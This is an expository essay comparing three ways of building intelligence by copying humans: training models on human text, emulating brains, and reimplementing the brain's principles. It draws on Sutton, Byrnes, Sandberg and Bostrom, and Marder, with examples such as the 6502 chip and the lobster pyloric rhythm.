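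The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and their colleagues (2025) explain large AI models entirely in terms of culture. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses a vast amount of information about who makes and wants a product, and buyers can use the price without knowing the details. A language model compresses a body of writing in a similar way. Someone who asks it for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

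On this view, large models are not early versions of an intelligent agent, and making them larger won't change that. People can perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs and invent new goals. Farrell and colleagues say that without this kind of innovation "there would be no point to imitation", because nobody would have anything worth copying. They accept that an artificial system could one day innovate in this way. Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi repeated the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) and called the opposing view a category error.

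Comparing a model to a library catalog explains a lot about pretraining, including why models are most reliable on subjects that many people have written about. The comparison fits less well once a model is trained by reinforcement learning, because the model can then get better at mathematics by attempting problems and getting feedback on which answers were right, which a catalog can't do.

Language is the clearest case of a copied step. If Prokopenko and colleagues are right that symbolic language was one of the truly difficult transitions, then every pretrained model has acquired the product of a hard step in a few months, without repeating the step or gaining the ability to invent a language. From the late 1970s, deaf children at new schools in Nicaragua created a sign language with its own grammar, though nobody had taught them one. A language model with no language in its training data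 would have nothing to imitate. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel did get small networks to develop a simple code without human examples, but they did it by rewarding the networks for cooperating in a simulated world.

### Imitating people and learning from experience

Sutton, the inventor of temporal-difference learning, doubts that human text is even a good starting point. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he said that a language model learns what a person did in some situation, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. An animal that expects food and finds none can correct its expectation. Pretraining measures a sentence only by how closely it resembles what someone wrote, not by whether it is right. Sutton denies that this gives a model prior knowledge for later practice to improve on, because prior knowledge is a first guess at the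 truth and he sees nothing in the setup that would count as the truth.

Sutton also thinks text records the smaller part of human ability. In his opinion, anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, and language is a thin layer on top. Patel answered with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. A hunter in the Arctic can't work out alone how to make the bait, find a seal and prepare the meat safely. He has to copy his elders, perhaps with a few small changes. Sutton agreed, but said that copying was a small addition to trial-and-error learning and prediction, which people share with other animals.

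Part of this disagreement is about which evolutionary step was hard. If it was evolving a squirrel's way of learning, text contains almost nothing of that step, but if the hard step came later, text may contain much of it. The evidence from octopuses and crows favors the second possibility. But what was easy for evolution can still be hard for engineers, who have built machines that write essays but none that matches a squirrel's abilities in a tree. Sutton himself mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for animals are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

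Sutton's claim about prior knowledge is hard to reconcile with what happened when developers combined imitation with practice. OpenAI's Minecraft agent learned almost nothing from rewards until it had imitated people, and DeepSeek's R1 began as a pretrained model. In both cases the later training had a goal by which the imitated behavior could be judged right or wrong. In a reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argues that imitation and reinforcement learning lie on a continuum. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. He also compares human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for the civilization that used them.

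When pressed, Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge never has to be bad in principle, but that in practice researchers become attached to that knowledge and lose to those who use methods that learn from experience alone. AlphaGo Zero showed this pattern in Go. Sutton's claim is a forecast about where the best systems will eventually come from, so text could still be the fastest way to get started.

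### What a diary leaves out

A model trained on text can't recover things that the text doesn't determine. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on one person's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if someone asks about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make up a memory. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

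A diary contains far less information than the brain that wrote it. Someone who writes 1,000 words a day for 50 years produces roughly 100 million bits of text, at about 1 bit per character. A brain has at least 10^14 connections, so even at 1 bit per connection, the diary contains about a millionth of the information needed to specify them. A huge number of different brains could therefore have written the same diary.

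Even Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens contain only about 6 × 10^13 bits, less than the 10^14 needed to describe the wiring of a single brain, and they come from a great many people. But that is about 10,000 times what the human genome can hold, so the text has room for a description of the brain's learning rules. It may not contain one, though, since very different learners might write the same things.

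The usual reply to the diary argument is that predicting enough text forces a model to represent whatever produced it. For example, there are 810,000 possible sums of two three-digit numbers, and a model with limited storage does better by learning addition than by memorizing them all. Patel similarly told Sutton that no model could imitate trillions of tokens without building a model of the world. Sutton answered that the people being imitated have a model of the world, and that predicting what they would say is different from predicting what will happen.

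Kenneth Li and colleagues tested the idea on a small scale in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a network to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. They could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to match, so in this case learning to predict the text had produced a model of the board.

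Othello is an ideal case because the moves fully determine the board. A diary does not determine its writer's unrecorded memories, so a predictor can at best guess something typical. More diaries would improve its model of typical childhoods but would not supply this writer's missing memories. Pretraining should therefore recover causes that many writers share and that leave clear traces in their writing, such as arithmetic, grammar and the behavior of common objects. It should do worse with anything people rarely write down.

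A model that learns to do what people do may use a different method. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked it to explain its method, it described carrying the one, as schools teach. It had copied the answers and the explanation from people, but training had produced a different mechanism.

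### The algorithm that nobody has copied

Byrnes argues that the most important thing missing from language models is the brain's method of learning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes the cortex as a largely uniform learning algorithm, implemented in about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. Researchers have proposed dozens of contradictory theories of what the layers do. He reasons that if one of these theories were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that did everything the cortex does, but the existing simulations are only toy models.

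Byrnes takes the cortex as proof that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" can exist, and he thinks language models lack it. Humans invented farming, science and rockets without outside help, using one brain design that has changed little since they split from chimpanzees. He expects that a machine with the right algorithm could match people after training on something like a single gaming graphics card. He doesn't expect language models ever to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human intervention.

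Karpathy draws a different conclusion from the cortex. He told Patel that the transformer might already be something like a piece of cortical tissue, since both can learn from almost any kind of data, but he thinks other parts of the brain are still missing. If he is right, the copy is incomplete, but engineers have already reached one of its central parts by another route. Pope's argument also gives culture much of the credit for farming and rockets, and people with the same brains lived for tens of thousands of years without either.

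The best evidence for Byrnes's view is how little data people need. Patel (2026) estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 100,000 to a million times as many. This gap would be very surprising if pretraining had copied the brain's learning algorithm.

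Some of the gap between the amount of data children and language models learn from comes from counting only the words a child hears, when the child also sees. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues used recordings from guinea pigs to estimate that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. With some allowance for the overlap between the two eyes, that comes to about 2.4 × 10^15 bits by the age of 12. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so the child has received about 15 times as much information.

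But most of that information may not matter for general intelligence. Patel points out that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, and that a deaf person who relies on signing and reading takes in even less language than his estimate assumes. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes the same argument, and adds that an image is usually equivalent to a few hundred or thousand tokens. The essay also suggests that children have a different advantage, which is that they can explore and ask questions to find the information they lack, while a model in pretraining has to take whatever comes next.

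People also bring a lot of prior knowledge to a new task. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that its ladders, keys and monsters no longer looked like what they were. Players needed more than 20 minutes to finish the altered game, compared with under 2 minutes for the original. Similarly, a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 16 years learning how objects move. A pretrained model can also learn quickly when it starts with the right knowledge. For example, it may use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading the manual once.

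Size is another possible explanation, since larger networks need fewer examples. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, and Patel puts the largest models at about 5 trillion parameters. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the error L of a language model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes, A and B are constants, and the researchers estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. If developers divide their computing power optimally between size and data, the size term is β/α, or about 0.82, times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the total error. The amount of data could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. By this formula, size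 can't account for a 100,000-fold gap.

The formula describes one way of training, though, and developers had little reason to use less text because it has been so plentiful. Training a model on the same text up to four times works nearly as well as training it on four times as much new text. A model can also practice inside a simulation it has learned, as Dreamer did in Minecraft. Methods like these get more out of each example but usually take more computation, so they might narrow the gap without making it possible to train on a single graphics card.

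Patel's strongest evidence concerns the training that follows pretraining, when models have already learned from a large body of human text. He writes that a programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another language, but developers still pay hundreds of experts to produce examples and grading rules for each new skill. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a single problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student attempts it once or twice. Earlier knowledge can explain these differences only if people have a kind of knowledge that text doesn't supply.

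So something that helps people learn is probably missing from the copy. It could be a single algorithm, as Byrnes thinks, or inborn expectations about the world, or the specialized training signals that Marblestone describes. The size of the gap doesn't show which of these is missing, or that people must be the ones to find it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that AI systems could become good enough at AI research to design a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. In that case, copying human knowledge would have helped engineers find a substitute for the missing part.

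### Whether a copy stops at the level of its source

Byrnes thinks imitation of human text is naturally limited to existing human knowledge. A perfect imitator of one mediocre chess player would play mediocre chess, but a model trained on many players can do better than any of them, because they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each of ten players finds the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of many bad moves. The best move will usually be the most popular, so a model that always chooses the most popular move will usually be right.

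Edwin Zhang and colleagues found this effect in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it reached a rating of about 1,500 when it always chose the move to which it gave the highest probability. A player with a 500-point lead would be expected to score about 95 percent against the best players in the training data. But a model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 gained little. The researchers think stronger players' games were less varied, which left fewer individual mistakes to cancel out. The method also can't correct a mistake that everyone makes.

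Reinforcement learning might take a model further, but researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or only draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, and let each model try a problem many times. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each try has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^k of solving it at least once in k tries, which is 92 percent when p is 1 percent and k is 256.

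The trained models did better with one try, but with hundreds of tries the original models caught up and then overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made good solutions more frequent without creating new ones, and had made some rare solutions rarer. Distillation from a stronger model did add solutions that the original model lacked.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied that many of the original models' successes after many tries were lucky. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 64 percent chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. When Wen and colleagues also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models stayed ahead. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the solutions by hand and found sound reasoning behind most of them.

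In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt, and it improved most on tasks where the original had been weakest. So the limit Yue and colleagues reported may have been typical of the shorter training runs of the time rather than a limit of reinforcement learning itself.

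The distinction also matters less for long tasks. If a proof takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. If practice raises its success rate on each step to 99 percent, it will complete the proof about 60 percent of the time. The model could already do every step, but it can now effectively prove the theorem. It still had to be capable of each step at the start, which is why Patel says that reinforcement learning works only if a model has some chance of finding the right answer, and that developers need so many human examples to give it that chance.

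AI systems that began by imitating people aren't limited to what people already know, at least in mathematics. In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of a problem that might remain unsolved even after billions of dollars of effort. A proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. The training data can't have contained the proof, because nobody had found it.

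Mathematics may be the first field in which systems trained on human text surpass the people who wrote it. Sutton set it apart in his conversation with Patel because a mathematician can compute the consequences of an assumption, but has to learn the consequences of a physical action by observation. A system can also check a proof without waiting for an experiment. The same conditions let AlphaGo Zero surpass human players, but most of what people do lacks them. The proof also doesn't settle whether the brain's learning algorithm is still undiscovered, because a system could make up for inefficient learning with more data and computation.

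Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test outside pure mathematics. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Much of the material for the theory already existed. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein had argued in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, so the model could check its answer against an observation.

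Success would be strong evidence that a system trained on human text can make a conceptual advance of its own in physics, provided that the training data contained no later text. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use for pretraining. A model that needs 100,000 times as much language as a person might fail because it had too little training data.

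## How much must be understood before a solution can be copied

A developer can train a model on human text without knowing how a brain works. Copying the brain itself requires some understanding of it, and researchers disagree about how much.

The neuroscientist David Marr, working with Tomaso Poggio, separated three things a person can understand about a system that processes information: what it computes, what procedure it uses, and what it is made of. For example, the cells in an eye that respond to movement compute the direction in which something is moving. The two main theories of their procedure both involve comparing signals from neighboring light detectors. In one, the circuit delays the signal from one detector and responds if it arrives together with the signal from the next. In the other, a delayed signal from the wrong side blocks the response. The circuit is made of neurons,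 synapses and the chemicals that carry signals across the synapses.

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes quotes a history of neuroscience according to which supporters of the two theories of how flies detect motion have argued for over half a century. Even a 2017 map of the fly's motion circuit, showing which synapses excite and which inhibit, did not settle the argument. An engineer building a motion detector doesn't need the answer, because either procedure works. An emulation of a fly has to follow the fly's own procedure, but it will do so if it copies the cells accurately enough, even if nobody has identified that procedure.

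### Emulation without an explanation

Sandberg and Bostrom base their case for emulation on this last possibility. They distinguish functional understanding, which is knowing what a part does and why that is useful, from knowing how the part is organized and how it responds to signals. In their view, an emulation needs a database of low-level facts about the brain and local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, but not an explanation of why the whole is intelligent.

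Sandberg and Bostrom's example is the theory that neurons firing in step allow the brain to combine separate features into one concept. If the theory is right, a correct simulation of the neurons will produce this synchronized firing, even if the programmers have never heard of it. Sandberg and Bostrom say that modelers still need some understanding to recognize which data are relevant and to test the result.

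Understanding can also reduce the computing power needed. A modeler who simulated every molecule in a brain would need few theories about the brain, because physicists understand the mechanics of molecules well. But if simulating only the neurons' spikes is enough, knowing that would cut the computation by 25 orders of magnitude, according to the Roadmap's estimates.

This depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the existence of a level of detail below which nothing affects the behavior of interest. A programmer can predict what a computer will do by following its bits, without tracking the electric currents that carry them. Turbulent fluids have no such level, because small eddies keep changing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level either. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still called the choice of necessary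 details a "central, unresolved question".

### A processor that anyone can copy

Scale separation makes it possible to copy a system perfectly without understanding it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had stripped the casing from one, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. Programmers used this wiring diagram to build a simulator accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

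A programmer can simulate a computer chip from its wiring and a rule for how a transistor responds to its inputs, without knowing that certain transistors form a circuit for adding numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom have exactly this kind of copy in mind.

Jonas and Kording then treated the simulated chip as a brain and tried to work out how it processes information. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two games. The transistors carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game, so a neuroscientist who called one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be mistaken.

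Other standard methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none of them had a direct role in setting it. A statistical test for influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. Another method picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods led to the description engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

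In their test, Jonas and Kording recorded only the start of three games, and they think they might have learned more by making the chip repeat a single operation. But they had complete data and could do any experiment they liked, advantages that neuroscientists don't have when they study a brain. *Neuroscience needs behavior* uses the study to illustrate how hard it is to work out a process by examining the processor.

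### A circuit that worked on one chip

A wiring diagram was enough for the 6502 because its designers had made every transistor act as a switch. Evolution isn't bound by such rules. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes a circuit designed by artificial evolution on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic gates users can reconnect by loading a file. He tested each candidate on the chip itself and bred from the best.

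The task was to tell a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one without a clock or any external components (Elektor, *Circuit Shorts*, 2021). This is difficult because a gate switches in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of even the faster signal lasts tens of thousands of times longer. After thousands of generations, evolution produced a circuit that could tell them apart with 37 gates.

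Some of these gates had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them. Byrnes adds that the circuit behaved differently on other chips of the same model. Some transistors were not acting as switches, and parts of the circuit seem to have influenced one another through electromagnetic fields or the power supply. So a full list of gates and connections, which was enough to copy the 6502, would not be enough to copy this much smaller circuit. Anyone copying it would also have to measure the physical quirks of the particular chip it ran on.

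Someone who knew the circuit's purpose could ignore all of this and write a replacement in a few minutes, even though nobody has fully explained the evolved circuit. With a clock that ticks a million times a second, a program can count the ticks in each cycle of the signal. It will count about 1,000 for the slow signal and 100 for the fast one, so any threshold well between the two will separate them.

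### Whether brains keep their signals separate

An exchange between Hanson and the writer Tim Lee is mainly about whether a brain is more like the 6502 or Thompson's circuit. Lee argued that people can emulate a computer only because its designers specified which details matter. Nobody wrote a specification for the brain, so modelers have to guess, and Lee expected their small errors to grow as they do in a weather forecast.

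Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple* (originally "Signal Processors Decouple") that natural selection designed brains too. A brain can reliably turn particular inputs into useful outputs only if its signals are mostly unaffected by the many other physical changes inside it. Weather has no such function, so nothing keeps its large patterns separate from its small ones. Hanson pointed out that brains keep working after a knock on the head or under mild drugs. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he says that an emulation requires knowing how each type of cell processes signals, but not why that works at higher levels.

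Thompson's circuit is a counterexample to the general argument, because it processes signals without keeping them separate. But Thompson tested every candidate on the same chip, so circuits could exploit its quirks without scoring worse. Genes have to build brains that work in many bodies under varying conditions. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly* describes nerve circuits for a crab's stomach and heart that tolerate large changes in acidity, although the two respond differently to the extremes. So brains are probably easier to copy than Thompson's circuit.

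It is uncertain how much easier a brain's tolerance of disturbances makes it to copy, because natural selection protects a brain only against disturbances that its ancestors met. A brain on mild drugs still has all its parts, but a copy may lack a chemical signal that every working brain has had for hundreds of millions of years, and there is no reason to expect a brain to tolerate its absence.

Hanson also cited as evidence the 200,000 people who had artificial ears. These implants don't reproduce the ear's cells. They divide sound into frequency bands and stimulate the hearing nerve accordingly. Engineers could design them because they knew what the ear computes. The example therefore shows that people can replace a part whose function they understand, but it is weaker evidence that they can copy one whose function they don't understand. Lee made a similar objection, saying that Hanson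 now seemed to accept that people must understand the brain in some detail.

Lee also doubted that knowing the parts would be enough, citing protein folding, where biologists knew a great deal about proteins but couldn't efficiently calculate their folded shapes. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since learned from known examples to predict the shapes of most proteins without simulating how they fold. Copying a system's results can therefore succeed where simulating its parts takes too much computation.

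### Choosing what to measure

Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation", thinks the 2008 Roadmap left out a central problem. In a 2014 interview with MIRI, a research institute that studies AI safety, he said that the Roadmap concentrated on collecting structural data and didn't explain how to identify an unknown system. System identification means observing the inputs and outputs of a "black box" and working out a function that turns one into the other. Researchers must first decide which signals count. With an unfamiliar computer chip, they would record whether each voltage was above or below a threshold and ignore the heat. Nobody has a complete list of the signals that matter in a brain.

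Koene's example of success is Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus. Berger recorded the spikes entering and leaving part of the hippocampus and fitted a formula called a Volterra series:

y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(i) x(t−i) + Σ k₂(i, j) x(t−i) x(t−j) + …

Here x is the input, y is the output, and the recordings determine the k values. Each k₁ value measures the effect of the input i time steps ago, and each k₂ value measures the extra effect of a particular pair of inputs. We don't have to know what the cells in between are doing. But a formula that covers the last 100 time steps already has 100 k₁ values and 5,050 k₂ values.

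This becomes a serious problem if a neuron's behavior depends on something that happened hours ago, as some neurons' behavior does. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes discusses how animals learn to avoid a food that made them sick hours later. A new taste sets off two chemical changes in part of the cortex. Both begin within about half an hour, and one fades after three hours and the other after eight. Eight hours contain 28.8 million milliseconds, which form about 4 × 10^14 pairs. A modeler who knew about the delay could represent it with one or two slowly changing variables, but one who didn't might record for a few seconds at a time and be unable to make sense of the results.

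Byrnes also gives the example of breastfeeding. While an infant suckles, neurons in the hypothalamus release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin every few minutes, which makes milk flow. Biologists spent decades working out how the neurons synchronize, because no synapses or direct electrical contacts link them. A 2008 computer model finally reproduced the pulses with neurons that release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that usually receive signals. But a programmer who wanted only the result could write a rule that releases oxytocin every few minutes during suckling.

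The remaining examples include synapses that join three neurons instead of two, neurons that store information by changing which genes are active, and supporting cells that follow a daily cycle. Some receptors can alter almost anything in a cell over almost any length of time. A map of neurons and connections could easily omit all of these. Byrnes also cites the failure to emulate the worm *C. elegans*. He concedes that this isn't decisive, because someone who worked on that project is still hopeful about emulation.

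Byrnes agrees with supporters of direct emulation that the first step is to map a human connectome, but he would then work out what the brain's circuits do before trying to run a copy. Researchers who know what a circuit does can tell when the scan has missed something essential and go back to measure it. Without that knowledge, they have a simulation that doesn't match the brain and don't know why.

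He also argues that understanding functions may take no more work than characterizing parts. The human genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body, so he doubts that the brain has more than a few thousand distinct functional circuits. But the same genes build the parts, which should limit how many kinds of part there are. The gene count therefore suggests that both tasks are finite, but we can't tell from it which is smaller.

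Biologists have also already found his examples, mostly by studying one behavior at a time. This suggests that people can discover odd mechanisms without understanding the whole brain, though it takes longer, and in the oxytocin case the biologists knew what result to look for. Koene moved closer to Byrnes's position in a later podcast interview and called his earlier emphasis on mechanisms alone a bit naive. He said that the builders of a model hippocampus need to know fairly well how a human hippocampus works to check whether the model works the same way. They can still copy an individual's memories without understanding everything about that person.

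### Thirty neurons in a lobster's stomach

The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells that moves parts of the stomach in lobsters and crabs, is a good place to test these claims because it is so small. According to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*, it has 26 to 30 neurons, depending on the species, and produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm repeats about once a second and the gastric mill rhythm every 5 to 15 seconds. Biologists have known the ganglion's wiring for decades but still can't fully explain how it works.

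Even finding the wiring was difficult. Marder (2015), in *Understanding Brains*, recalls that she and Judith Eisen recorded from three types of neuron in the early 1980s and found that nine different circuits would explain the recordings equally well. They identified the real one by using light to disable neurons one at a time. One type of neuron turned out to inhibit another through the third type, not directly as it had seemed.

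Knowing the right circuit was not enough to explain how it works. Marder describes a model with five neurons in which three different mechanisms can change the rhythm in almost the same way. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* points out that a wiring diagram is static, whereas chemicals called neuromodulators and the neurons' own recent activity keep changing how strongly synapses act. Adding biological detail to a model doesn't necessarily solve this. Marder warns that as models become more realistic they "inevitably become more wrong", because each new detail brings its own approximations.

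This is strong evidence that a mechanism can't be read from a wiring diagram alone, but weaker evidence against emulation, because people may be able to reproduce a circuit they can't explain. Sandberg and Bostrom listed this ganglion among the few networks whose models were not far simpler than the networks themselves. A model of it can generate a realistic rhythm while biologists still argue about which of several mechanisms the animal uses.

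Wiring is more informative when researchers already know what a circuit is for. The review *Connectomes* describes a study of the giant fiber neurons in the fly's escape circuit. A map of the male fly's nerve cord showed that eight other neurons connect to them in a way that could influence the escape. When researchers activated those eight neurons with light, the giant fiber neurons became easier to excite, as the map had suggested.

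### Rewriting the function

Byrnes argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that AI developers have little need to explain every mechanism in the brain, which people may never manage even for a worm. If a circuit does something useful, people can find out what that is and why it helps, then write ordinary code that does the same. For example, the lobster's ganglion is "horrifically complicated", but its job is to produce a rhythm, which takes one line of code. Byrnes therefore expects AI that borrows the brain's algorithms to arrive before anyone can upload a mind.

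He pointed to very short computer programs to show that simple parts can behave in ways nobody can explain. Nobody had been able to prove whether these programs would stop or run forever. In 2024, mathematicians settled the question for the shortest of them. That proof needed only more work and better tools, and the same may be true of explaining some of the brain's mechanisms.

Byrnes is most confident that the cortex can be understood, because he thinks its main job is to learn to predict events and choose actions that bring rewards. Anything that helps with this should have an explanation that people can follow. He is less sure about the brainstem and hypothalamus. An inborn reaction might have evolved without any neat purpose, because it helped ancestral humans in 500 situations and harmed them in 499.

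This leads Byrnes to the odd conclusion that human intelligence may be easier to understand than the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm. A commenter objected that he was comparing a few human abilities with everything the worm's nervous system does. Byrnes agreed that the worm would be easier to understand in a fair comparison. He clarified that an engineer who wants human intelligence knows what to aim for, whereas nobody can list all the small ways in which a worm's neurons help it survive.

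The argument works well for the rhythm because biologists know what the rhythm does. It is harder to apply to the inside of the cortex, where researchers roughly agree on the overall job but not on what the layers contribute. Even when people know what a function is, they can't always write readable code for it. For example, no one has written clear rules that recognize cats as well as a trained network does. Byrnes's claim is more plausible for the brain's learning methods than for what a brain has learned, and he expects an upload's learned content to remain a huge table of unreadable numbers.

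So far he has been right that capable AI would come before uploading. But developers built today's systems mainly by inventing their own learning methods and training them on human behavior, so his correct prediction doesn't show that people can read the brain's algorithms.

### One rhythm copied three ways

The pyloric rhythm shows what each kind of copying requires. Two neuron types, AB and PD, fire together, then LP fires, then PY, and the cycle repeats about once a second.

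A programmer can copy the principle with one line of Python, where `t` is the time in seconds:

`["PD", "LP", "PY"][int(3 * t) % 3]`

This gives each group a third of a second in turn. The programmer needs to know the order and the timing, and that these are what matter. If the animal's water gets warmer, the real rhythm speeds up, but the code still produces one cycle a second. Anyone who knows how temperature affects the rhythm can fix this by replacing the 3 with a larger number. If the circuit has another job that nobody has noticed, the code won't do it.

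Copying the mechanism means calculating the electric currents in each neuron. *Interrogating theoretical models of neural computation with emergent property inference* uses a five-neuron model in which each neuron's voltage V follows an equation of this form:

C dV/dt = −(I_leak + I_Ca + I_K + I_hyp + I_elec + I_syn) + noise

C is the neuron's capacity to store charge. The first four currents pass through the neuron's own membrane: a constant leak, a calcium current, a potassium current and one that switches on when the voltage is very low. The last two come from other neurons, through direct electrical contacts and chemical synapses. The modeler needs to know how strong each current is and how quickly it responds, but not what the rhythm is for.

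Many sets of values will produce the right rhythm. In 2004 Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated about 20 million versions of a simplified pyloric circuit, and more than 400,000 produced rhythms within the range recorded from real lobsters. Versions that behave the same at one temperature can differ at another, where one might speed up smoothly and another might stop. A model with the right values and the right temperature effects would speed up without its makers having to program the change. But if they left out a neuromodulator, they might not notice until they tested conditions in which it matters.

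The third option is to copy behavior by training a network to continue recordings of the rhythm. Recording neurons doesn't break the rule against looking inside here, because their firing pattern is the circuit's output. The network's developers need to know which signals to record, but not how the neurons work or what the stomach does with the signals. An hour of recording contains about 3,600 cycles, but if they are all nearly alike, the network learns little more from them than it would from a minute of recording. If every recording comes from cool water, the data don't determine what the network should do in warmer water. Recordings at several temperatures would help it with temperatures in between, but it might still miss the temperature at which the real rhythm breaks down.

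A commenter on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* proposes copying a whole mouse in much this way. Researchers would fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors and train a network to make a virtual mouse move just as the real one does. They could then train another network to predict the first network's settings from brain scans. This would require little neuroscience, but the copy would be reliable only in situations similar to those in the laboratory.

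### Repairing and improving a copy

Jonas and Kording mention the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's test of whether someone understands a system, which is whether they could fix it if it broke. By this test, people may be able to make a working copy of a system without understanding it. Byrnes imagines the source code of a brain emulation built without reverse engineering as a long list of numbered neurons, each with a profile of properties and a list of connections. Its owners could run it faster or make more copies, but random changes would mostly just break it. With reverse engineering, the code would have readable parts with names such as "value function", which people could deliberately alter.

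Byrnes, who worries about the risks of powerful AI, would prefer the unreadable version, although he doesn't think it is achievable. If it reproduced a kind and intelligent person, it would be hard for anyone to turn it into something more dangerous. With the readable version, people could try giving the cortex ten times as many neurons, or replace a person's natural drives with a desire to raise a company's share price.

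A copy might also help people understand the original later. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes emulations as instruments for studying nature's solutions so that people can use them elsewhere. Researchers could run far more experiments on an emulated brain than on a living one. But Jonas and Kording could experiment just as freely on their simulated chip and still did not discover how it worked. Researchers would therefore need better methods as well as a copy.

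| | Copying a principle | Copying a mechanism | Copying behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding needed | What the part does and why that is useful | Which signals matter and how each kind of part responds to them | What to record and, for further practice, what counts as success |
| Data needed | Enough to suggest an idea and test it | A wiring diagram, the properties of the parts, and recordings to check the result | Many examples from varied conditions |
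| What people may leave out unnoticed | Functions they didn't know about and hidden prerequisites | Slow or chemical signals that they didn't measure | Anything the examples don't reveal, including responses to rare situations |
| Repair and improvement | Usually possible, because the builders know what each part is for | Easy to run faster or duplicate, but hard to repair or redesign without functional understanding | Possible through more examples or practice, but specific faults are hard to locate |
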